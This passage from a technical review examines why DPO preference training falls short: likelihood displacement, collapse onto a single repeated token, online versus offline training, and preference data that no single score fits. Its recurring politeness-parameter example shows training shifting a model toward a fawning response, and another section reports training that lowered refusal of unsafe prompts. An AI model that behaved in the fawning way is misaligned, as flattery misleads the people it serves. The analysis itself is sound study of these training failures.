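The models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training to prefer one refusal to another resembles training to prefer "No" to "Never". The models had also written the rejected responses themselves, so it is less plausible that the problem started with lowering the probability of very unlikely text.

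Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rates. The riskier, high-scoring pairs mostly contain two refusals or two compliant answers. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on all the pairs had. When the researchers instead used a separate set of responses with human labels, the chosen responses became more likely and the models kept their tendency to refuse. This is good evidence that similar pairs caused the drop in refusals, but filtering also changed what the labels compared. In most of the discarded pairs, a reward model had chosen between two refusals or two compliant answers, so the label carried no information about whether to refuse.

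In experiments on ordinary dialogue, Ren's thesis reduced the squeezing effect by fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, which made the rejected ones less unlikely when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, the modified model was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses. After both models had four epochs of DPO, the modified one won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six epochs, it won 67% and 54%. Both models still sometimes fell into endless repetition, but the modified one did so less often. The extra fine-tuning also exposed the modified model to twice as many responses, which could have helped in other ways, but the reversal after DPO is what one would expect if squeezing had been hurting the model trained the usual way.

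Making the chosen responses less likely should do the most harm in mathematics, because only a few responses to a problem are correct and almost any probability they lose goes to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four papers, mostly from 2024, that found DPO tended to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning. Later results are more mixed, and DPO improved both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 on mathematics problems. The harm should be greatest when the chosen responses are better than anything the model writes unaided, since there are then no better responses to gain the lost probability. That fits Geng and colleagues' finding that Tülu got worse when trained on pairs in which both responses were far better than its own.

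### Which losses resist displacement?

If displacement caused much of DPO's weakness, a loss that prevented it should produce clearly better models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for such losses by replacing the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with the average of a function $f(t)$ over the reference model's responses. Here $t$ is the trained model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. The paper proves that a penalty can mitigate displacement only if $f$ has its minimum at $t=1$ or above.

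The KL divergence corresponds to $f(t)=t\log t$, where $t$ is a response's current probability divided by its original probability. This function is lowest at $t\approx0.37$, so the penalty for a single response, considered alone, is lowest when the response has lost 63% of its original probability. Over all possible responses, the KL divergence is still lowest when nothing changes, because other responses must gain the probability that one loses. But a preference dataset contains only a few of the possible responses, and the DPO loss leaves out the rest.

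The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, satisfies the condition. In experiments it clearly reduced displacement and degraded much less than DPO under over-optimisation, but it was only competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. This suggests that displacement does little harm to a well-tuned DPO model on those benchmarks, and that the danger comes from training too long or too hard. The condition is also only a necessary one, and the theory describes the optimal model, not how training reaches it.

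### Collapse onto a single token

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when preference training goes much too far. They regard displacement as routine and not harmful in itself, but describe a later danger, when the freed probability collects on one token and the model starts repeating it.

In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B learned to rank four responses to driving situations by how serious the physical consequences would be. The loss scored each response by its average log-probability per token. On 600 unseen lists, the trained model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. But the text it generated had collapsed into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt", which had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost. Given enough training with this loss, models from 14 of 17 families or sizes collapsed similarly.

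Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the final hidden embeddings that is almost the same at every position, for every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsed models, this shift lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. A loss that depends on the gap therefore does little to limit the shift. Eventually the shift raises one token's score above the scores of the tokens the original model would have written.

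Interventions confirmed the cause. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the collapsed model's token scores reduced degenerate outputs from 100% to 0%. The squeezing effect cannot account for this kind of collapse, because the tokens that came to dominate were typically 17 to 39 nats below the model's most likely ones at the start.

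Ordinary DPO did not collapse in these experiments. The table compares it on UltraFeedback with the per-token loss and with SimPO, a DPO variant that also averages over tokens and has no reference model. All runs started from Llama-2-7B without instruction tuning. The third column shows the per-token gap at which a pair's weight falls to about 1% of its initial value. The last column shows how often a public reward model scored the trained model's output higher than the original model's.

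| Loss | Training budget | Gap per token (nats) | Degenerate outputs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

DPO avoids this collapse because it sums log-probabilities over the whole response. Responses here average 182 tokens, so a small change at each token is enough to satisfy the loss. The reference model does not explain the difference, since adding one to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. DPO's protection is weaker when β is small. By the same formula, at β = 0.005, the value at which Tulu 2 produced degenerate output, DPO would keep widening the gap until it reached about 5.5 nats per token, more than twice SimPO's figure.

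Across 17 of the UltraFeedback runs, models that ranked held-out responses more accurately tended to have *lower* win rates (rank correlation −0.78). Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between losses, but because the runs used several different losses, the correlation does not show that better ranking makes any given DPO model worse. The chosen responses' log-probability can also be misleading. Gemma-2-9B ended its driving run with chosen responses slightly *more* likely than before, yet 11 of its 12 saved outputs cycled through forms of the word "crash".

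## How much of the shortfall comes from training on responses the model would not write?

Most of the responses that gain probability through likelihood displacement appear in no preference pair, so the DPO loss has no term for them. Several papers therefore attribute DPO's weaker results to a mismatch between the responses in the data and those the model writes itself. With this mismatch, probability can shift to responses nobody has judged, and the model gets no feedback on its current mistakes.

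### A bad solution with a perfect loss

Xu and colleagues illustrate the drift with three possible responses and one preference pair. The reference model never writes the third response, and the pair does not include it.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ is the probability of the chosen response and $b$ that of the rejected one, the DPO loss is

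$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The DPO loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$, even if the policy gives the unseen response 90% of the probability. PPO cannot learn such a policy, because any probability on a response that the reference model never writes makes the KL penalty infinite. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that the solutions PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

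The proof concerns which models minimise the loss, but training might never reach the bad ones. In this example it would not, because a softmax gives a response a probability of exactly zero only if its score is minus infinity, and no gradient step can raise such a score. A real language model gives every response some probability, so a fairer test starts from probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01.

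If each response has its own score, as in the earlier example with "blue" and "green", a DPO step does not change the unseen response's score. Its probability still falls, from 1% to 0.1% by the time the log-ratio gap reaches 6. The probability can rise for a while if the rejected response starts out much more likely than the chosen one. For example, if the chosen response starts at 10%, the rejected one at 89% and the unseen one at 1%, the unseen response rises to about 1.6%, still far below 90%, before falling again.

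The result changes when the responses share parameters. Suppose the rejected response is curt, the chosen one is polite and the unseen one is fawning, and a single politeness parameter controls all three scores. Raising it by 1 adds 1 to the polite response's score, 2 to the fawning one's and nothing to the curt one's. DPO can open a gap of 6 between the polite and curt responses' scores only by raising the parameter by 6.

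| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Separate scores, gap of 6 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| One shared parameter, gap of 6 | 0.11 | 0.0003 | 0.89 |

The last two rows have the same DPO loss, and the last one nearly reproduces Xu and colleagues' bad solution from a legitimate starting point. The model that learned to prefer three headings to two and then wrote 81 probably overshot in a similar way.

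RLHF can have the same problem. If its reward model extrapolated along the same line, with scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1 would have exactly the probabilities in the last row. RLHF does better only if its reward model scores the fawning response more appropriately than DPO's implicit reward does, or if training stops before reaching the optimum.

Xu and colleagues also trained a small neural network on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model used for PPO also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO still gave them low probabilities and found the best response. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty for this.

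Drift to unseen responses can also be an improvement. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers that determine its reward, and trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50. The best response was not among those 50. DPO made the chosen responses less likely on average and the best response more likely, as did online reinforcement learning. Both methods extrapolated correctly because 50 responses are enough to learn how each of the 16 numbers affects the reward.

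In a second simulation, with 500 unrelated responses, the data held no information about the unseen half, yet DPO still made that half more likely on average. Shared parameters cannot explain this if the responses really were independent. Plain gradient steps from equal starting probabilities cannot explain it either, because they never raise the total probability of the unseen responses. Some other feature of the setup, such as the optimiser or the starting point, must be responsible.

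### The coverage condition

Xu and colleagues' example depends on a preference that is never reversed, which implies an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. Song and colleagues prove a similar result with bounded rewards and a nearly correct implicit reward. For example, take a prompt where the correct implicit rewards need no added constant. If the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses are both 0.05 too low, the margin is still right, so the DPO loss does not change. But at β = 0.1, both probabilities are only $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of their optimal values, and the remaining 39% must go to responses outside the data. If the reference model never writes those responses, the KL divergence is infinite.

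To rule this out, Song and colleagues need the coverage condition mentioned earlier, under which no model that training could produce may write any response more than $C$ times as often as the reference model does:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\qquad\text{for every model }\pi\text{ that training could produce}$$

For RLHF, the same bound has to hold only for models that satisfy

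$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

where the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reason is simple. Staying at the reference model incurs no penalty, so the RLHF optimum must earn at least as much reward, net of its penalty, as the reference model does. Average reward can rise by at most $2R$, so the penalty, β times the divergence, cannot exceed $2R$ either. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward is a log-ratio of probabilities, which has no natural bound, whereas developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores.

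The weaker condition can still be hard to meet in practice. With $R=1$ and β = 0.1, the divergence can reach 20 nats. A model that always gives the same answer could stay within this limit even if the reference model wrote that answer only once in 485 million attempts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence still allows exponentially large ratios. Their theorem shows that RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's and can be much better, but it does not show how much of the measured gap comes from coverage.

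### Starting closer to the data

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of mismatch on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and ran DPO and PPO on the result. They then repeated both after further maximum-likelihood training on the safe responses in SafeRLHF. They measured the models' helpfulness and harm.

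| Llama-2-7B model | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Starting from the Alpaca model, DPO improved safety but reduced helpfulness. With the extra likelihood training first, both improved. The second run scored 2.57 points higher on helpfulness than the first, but that gain includes the effect of the extra training. If the SFT model in Xu and colleagues' final comparison is the one trained on safe responses, as its scores suggest, that training raised helpfulness from −2.62 to −2.12, and DPO then raised it to −1.62. On that reading, DPO lowered helpfulness by 1.57 points when it started from a model far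 from the preference data and raised it by 0.50 when it started from a closer one.

Xu and colleagues conclude that mismatch affects DPO more than PPO. The helpfulness scores do not support this, because PPO gained 2.78 from the same extra training, slightly more than DPO. The safety rates fit the claim, but PPO was already at 99.5% and had little room to improve.

Their results on APPS, a set of programming problems, are more convincing. DPO solved 0.24% of the problems within five attempts when the reference model was the pretrained CodeLlama-13B, and 12.8% when it was a fine-tuned version. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively. On the harder CodeContests problems, a 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2%. The DPO model solved 0.0%, and much of its output was meaningless code.

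Mismatch does not seem to be the whole problem, because DPO can also fall short on responses the model has written itself. On SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write new responses, labelled them with a reward model, ran DPO and repeated the cycle four times. The share of safe responses rose to 99.9%, matching PPO, but helpfulness ended at −2.96, below the −1.62 from DPO on the original pairs.

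On APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem, and test cases labelled them almost perfectly. DPO on these pairs did not improve on SFT at any model size. The 34-billion-parameter DPO model solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, against 38.6% for SFT and 44.4% for PPO. This is an imperfect test of training on the model's own responses, because the chosen program came from the dataset whenever all the model's attempts failed, which was common. Even so, including the model's own responses was not enough to make DPO competitive on code.

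### Online DPO against offline DPO

Comparing DPO with PPO changes the algorithm as well as the data. Swamy and colleagues kept the algorithm the same by using DPO in both arms. They trained offline DPO on the human-labelled TL;DR pairs. For online DPO, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model with one added layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. They generated these pairs once for the whole dataset, whereas many online methods collect new responses throughout training.

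The experiments used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the summaries of 600 posts. Online DPO beat offline DPO by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, both with all the human labels and with a small fraction of them. Both methods started from the same SFT model and took the same number of gradient steps with the same learning rate, batch size and β. Applying online DPO to a model already trained with offline DPO also improved it more than a second epoch on the original pairs did. These are strong controls, but two differences remain. The online pairs, made from the best and worst of 25 responses, have a wider quality gap than most human-labelled pairs. The online runs also divided the model's scores by the sampling temperature of 0.1 before computing probabilities, so the same β may not have constrained both methods equally.

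The result is puzzling because online DPO received no new human judgements. Its reward model learned from the same pairs as offline DPO, so the model's labels cannot contain more information about human preferences than those pairs do. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) had tested explanations such as more diverse data, better classification and larger models. According to Song and colleagues, it concluded that sampling from the current model was essential. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain how the samples help when they are labelled by a reward model trained on the old data.

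They considered several other explanations and argue that none is the whole story:

- **Better regularisation.** Online training may keep the model closer to its reference. But both arms used the same DPO penalty, and Song and colleagues' version of DPO with a KL penalty on the model's own responses still did worse than PPO.
- **Easier optimisation.** Extra samples might make a good solution easier to find, even if they carry no new information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed its win rate.
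- **A reward model that makes better use of varied data.** The human-labelled summaries came from many models. Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs written by the SFT model alone and labelled by GPT-4o, and online DPO still improved the offline DPO model.
- **Better generalisation to new kinds of response.** Reward models did pick better summaries than DPO's implicit reward from sets of new candidates. But they also predicted held-out labels from the original dataset better, so the advantage does not start with unfamiliar responses.

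Another result from the third experiment favours the mismatch explanation. When the SFT model had written all the offline pairs, online DPO starting from that model lost its usual advantage and only roughly matched offline DPO. The advantage returned when training continued from the offline DPO model, which had by then moved away from the SFT model.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by proposing that good responses are simpler to recognise than to write. A fairly simple rule may be enough to recognise an accurate summary, while writing one requires the right choice at every token. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that are optimal for some simple rule. Offline DPO searches among all models, including many that fit the preference pairs in more complicated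 ways. With unlimited data, reinforcement learning's advantage should disappear.

This explanation predicts that online training will not help when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, where online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by this score requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. With this judge, online DPO brought no improvement.

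Both results fit the theory, but they also follow from other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a preference dataset covers them much better, and the coverage argument therefore also implies a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the human summary cannot predict the score reliably, and no account of online training implies that an inaccurate reward model would help.

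Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained Pythia-1B with the DPO loss to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the 98.0% of a separate reward model, yet the model could not write a single correct cycle. So a model trained with DPO can learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones, and the difficulty of writing them cannot by itself explain why its implicit rewards are often less accurate than those of separate reward models.

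Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model scores a response from its internal representation of the whole text, which reflects meaning. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one phrase can lower that of another with the same meaning. To test this explanation, they trained four small models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, using four fixed phrasings of each. Both kinds of reward ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit rewards almost always favoured the disagreement, with an accuracy of about 2%.

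This is an extreme case, with only eight phrasings. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit rewards again did worse than separate reward models on paraphrases and translations, but matched or beat them on mathematics and code. These tests measure how well a model ranks responses, not how well it writes. They suggest how DPO could make bad unseen text more likely, since unseen phrasings of a rejected answer can gain probability while unseen phrasings of the chosen one lose it.

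### Dividing up the gap

If part of the online advantage comes from having a better judge, offline DPO should improve when it can use that judge on the old responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using Pythia-2.8B and the Anthropic dialogues. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label the training pairs and score the results. Their method, DP3O, fits a smaller reward model to the pairs, then trains on the same pairs but partly replaces each win-or-lose label with the smaller model's estimated probability of a win. The comparison method, iterative DPO, uses the smaller reward model to label new responses over three rounds.

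| Method | New responses | Win rate against the base model | Win rate against the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | 78.6% | 47.9% |
| DP3O | No | 82.7% | 53.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 84.3% | 61.1% |

Probability labels closed about 70% of the gap between offline and iterative DPO on the first measure and 40% on the second. The remaining shares, about 30% and 60%, are rough estimates of what the model's own responses added. Iterative DPO's lead over DP3O of almost eight points against the chosen responses is substantial, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. Softer labels alone do not explain DP3O's gain, because two methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO.

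The setup favours reward models because the simulated judge, unlike real judges, exactly follows the Bradley-Terry model that the smaller reward model assumes. The benefit of new responses also depends heavily on label quality. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, offline DPO still won 52.1% of comparisons with the base model, but iterative DPO won only 16.8%. With that much noise, the smaller reward model ranked responses poorly, and each round trained the language model further on those mistakes.

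### What this means for fine-tuning on chosen responses

Like DPO, maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on chosen responses is offline and gives the model no feedback on its own responses. The advantage of online training is therefore no reason to expect DPO to do worse than this fine-tuning. Neither Swamy and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared DPO with the same model trained further on the chosen responses alone.

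Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning limits how much probability can shift to other responses more than DPO does, because its loss rises whenever the chosen response becomes less likely, whichever response gains. In the example with the politeness parameter, fine-tuning on the polite response raises the parameter by about 1.95 and stops. The polite response then has a probability of 78%, and the curt and fawning ones have 11% each. If the parameter rose further, the polite response would lose more probability to the fawning one than it gained from the curt one. Because the responses share the parameter, fine-tuning still makes the unseen fawning response eleven times as likely as before. DPO on this one pair would keep raising the parameter until the fawning response had nearly all the probability.

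Drift can therefore explain why DPO sometimes does worse than a likelihood-trained model, as it did on code, though Xu and colleagues did not track which responses gained probability in those runs. Drift should matter most when the starting model would rarely write anything like the responses in the pairs. Likelihood training on those responses before DPO reduces the mismatch, and on SafeRLHF it may have turned DPO's effect on helpfulness from a loss into a gain. But the mismatch can still return as DPO moves the model away from the data. This may be why online DPO could still improve a model that had already been through offline DPO on responses from its own starting model.

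## Can DPO fit the preference labels and still favour the rejected responses?

It can, because the DPO loss depends on how much the two responses' log-probabilities have changed from the reference model, not on which response is now more likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40. If training moves them to −48 and −42, the chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 2, so the margin is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Because the margin is positive, the pair counts as correctly ordered in the training log. But the rejected response's log-probability is still 6 higher, which makes it about 400 times as likely as the chosen one, down from about 22,000 times before training.

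Chen, Malladi and colleagues give a formula for how hard such a pair is to correct in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one, which is 10 in the example. The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The table applies this at β = 0.1. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693.

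| Reference model's lead for the rejected response, $c$ | Loss at which the two responses draw level | Pair's weight in the gradient at that point |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (chosen response ahead) | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

To overturn a lead of 10 for the rejected response, DPO has to halve the loss on that pair. To overturn a lead of 50, it has to reduce the loss to a hundredth of its starting value. By the time the loss is that low, the pair has almost no weight left in training.

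### Ranking accuracy before and after DPO

Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. On several common datasets, most of the reference and preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60%. On AlpacaFarm comparisons, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B both ranked only 42% of pairs correctly.

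Length explains part of this. Chosen responses are usually longer, and longer responses have lower log-probabilities. When the researchers divided the log-probabilities by length, the two models rose to 54% and 53%, still close to chance.

The paper compares these figures with the accuracy of a model that optimises the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. At that optimum, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are the reference model's odds multiplied by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where α is the share of raters who preferred the chosen response. With α = 0.75 and β = 0.1, as in the earlier example with A and B, this is enough to overturn a log-probability lead of almost 11 for the rejected response. Over a range of β values, the median ideal accuracy for the two DPO models was 99% without length normalisation, so real models are very far from the optimum.

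Chen and colleagues ran DPO on the Anthropic dialogues with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order. The pairs hardest to correct were much longer.

Low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model writes poor responses. In the opening example, even the more likely response has a probability of about 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, so the model will practically never write either one. The quality of the responses it does write is what matters, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of that. In their Pythia runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

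Fine-tuning on chosen responses has the same weakness. The researchers fine-tuned several pretrained models this way, and ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. They find this unsurprising because the training does not compare the chosen response with the rejected one.

### Does the equivalence with RLHF depend on the reference model?

Yang and colleagues see these misranked pairs as evidence of a hidden assumption in DPO. Write δ for a model's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The RLHF optimum satisfies

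$$\delta^*=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

They argue that DPO assumes δ* is positive for every pair, meaning that the optimal model favours the response people preferred. When the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly, δ* is negative and finite, but the DPO loss keeps falling as δ grows. They conclude that the two methods have the same objective only if δ* is positive for every pair in the data.

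This conclusion does not follow. With one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as δ grows whether δ* is positive or negative, so the sign of δ* does not affect the argument. The loss keeps falling because each pair has only one label, a problem Azar and colleagues had already identified. If the data contain both labels in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the expected DPO loss is lowest at δ*, even when δ* is negative. Yang and colleagues accept in their appendix that the algebra behind the DPO loss holds for either sign.

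Their second argument, about training, is more persuasive. A model can get stuck with the chosen response still less likely than the rejected one, because the pair's weight shrinks as the gap closes. The table above suggests that this is a serious obstacle when the rejected response leads by 30 or more, but a modest one when it leads by 10.

Yang and colleagues found that their condition failed for 45.5% of pairs at β = 0.1, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The average reward term in the formula was 0.20, which means an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges with that reward gap would prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time, so the rewards they used are probably on too small a scale. The scale has a limited effect on the failure rate, though, because δ<sub>ref</sub> varies so much between pairs, with a standard deviation of 47. If its distribution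 is roughly normal, about 37% of pairs would still fail the condition with a reward gap of 1.10 (a 75% preference).

Despite these violations, DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.5% to 25.1%. Yang and colleagues' alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), reached 26.6%. CPO subtracts an extra amount from each margin, so the model needs a wider margin to reach the same loss. In the published formula, this amount is proportional to the sum of 1/π<sub>ref</sub> for the two responses. For a response with a log-probability of −50, 1/π<sub>ref</sub> is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, so the experiments presumably used a rescaled version.

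CPO's advantage over DPO was larger when the reference model was deliberately bad. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran each method on the rest. DPO scored 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that a bad reference model hurts DPO more than CPO. The experiment didn't include RLHF, so it doesn't show that DPO and RLHF give different results.

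Another of their tests weakens the proposed explanation. They removed the supposed flaw directly by modifying DPO so that a reference model could never count as favouring the rejected response. This version scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge, so most of CPO's advantage over it must come from something other than avoiding that flaw.

The loss for fine-tuning on chosen responses has no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the model improves on a pair, so training keeps raising the probability of a chosen response that the model ranks below the rejected one. But it usually raises the probability of similar rejected responses too, so the ranking rarely changes.

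### Preferences that no single score can represent

So far the labels have been right and the Bradley-Terry model has described them correctly. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study what happens when it does not. Their test uses triangles of responses. Let $f(y_1,y_2)$ be the log-odds that judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. If every response has a single score, these log-odds are differences between scores, so they cancel around any triangle:

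$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)=0$$

Suppose judges prefer A to B and B to C, each 75% of the time. Both log-odds are 1.10, so the scores imply log-odds of 2.20 for A over C, or a 90% preference. If judges prefer A to C only 75% of the time, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 1.10 instead of zero. No set of scores can fit these preferences exactly, even though they rank the three responses consistently. With equal numbers of each pair, the best fit predicts 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 82% for A over C.

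If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 75% of the time, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so DPO learns no preference among them.

Wills and colleagues prove that the average squared triangle sum limits how well DPO can predict the labels, however large the model or dataset. If the dataset pairs the three responses at random, DPO's lowest possible loss is about 0.008 nats above that of a perfect predictor in the ordered example, and 0.087 in the cycle. Inconsistent preferences can therefore add very little to the loss as long as they don't form cycles. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle sums in real preference data to future work.

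Fine-tuning on chosen responses makes no assumption about scores. It targets the distribution of winners, which exists for any preferences. But in the cycle each response wins equally often, so fine-tuning doesn't learn to favour any of them either.

Disagreement between people can cause such violations. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that a group's preferences generally do not follow the Bradley-Terry model even if each member's do. In one of their examples, three equally common types of reader judge summaries of three lengths.

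| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Chance of beating a random summary | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.9% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but win slightly more comparisons, because a label doesn't record how strongly a reader feels. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO ranks responses by the last row, which voting theorists call the Borda count. If the reference model writes all three lengths equally often and β is 0.1, DPO raises the share of medium summaries from 33% to 36%. A model that maximised average reward under the same penalty would write them less than 2% of the time.

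Fine-tuning on chosen responses has exactly the same flaw. When one model writes both responses, fine-tuning multiplies each response's probability by twice its Borda count. It changes the model less than DPO does, so it raises the share of medium summaries only to 33.5%. RLHF's reward model also has this flaw, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous labels.

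Mixed preferences also make DPO's result depend on which pairs the dataset contains, even with unlimited data. In another example, with two types of reader and three responses, raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order in which DPO ranks the other two.

### Models that cannot express the right policy

DPO can also fail when the language model cannot represent the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues prove that in this case, if the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF still finds the best policy the language model can represent, while DPO can miss it.

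The earlier example with a single politeness parameter shows how this can happen. Suppose the true rewards are 0 for the curt response, 1 for the polite one and −1 for the fawning one, and the training data consists of unlimited, accurately labelled pairs of the reference model's responses. Increasing the parameter still raises the fawning response's score twice as fast as the polite one's. The table gives the solution for each method at β = 0.1.

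| | Curt | Polite | Fawning | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0.57 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 19% | 75% | 6% | 0.69 |
| DPO | 0% | 1% | 99% | −0.98 |

Almost all informative pairs compare a curt response with a polite one. DPO raises the parameter until it predicts those labels well, by which point the model mostly gives the fawning response. RLHF raises it much less because it evaluates the responses the model actually writes. Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning improves the model only a little, but it avoids this failure because few of the chosen responses are fawning.

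DPO has the advantage when the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward. RLHF then optimises the wrong reward, while DPO can still find the right policy if the language model is flexible enough. Shi and colleagues tested limits on each model with GPT-2-large on safety data, using an existing reward model to provide the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the language model's layers, but online DPO won when they trained only the reward model's last block and output layer. They expect limits on the language model to be the more common problem because, as Swamy and colleagues also argue, a language model has more to learn than a reward model.

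In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of limited capacity in ordinary DPO training. They measured each pair's difficulty by its loss under models trained on other pairs. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when DPO training left out the hardest 40% to 50% of pairs. With Qwen 2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3B model to 81% for the 14B model, as one would expect if larger models can learn from harder pairs.

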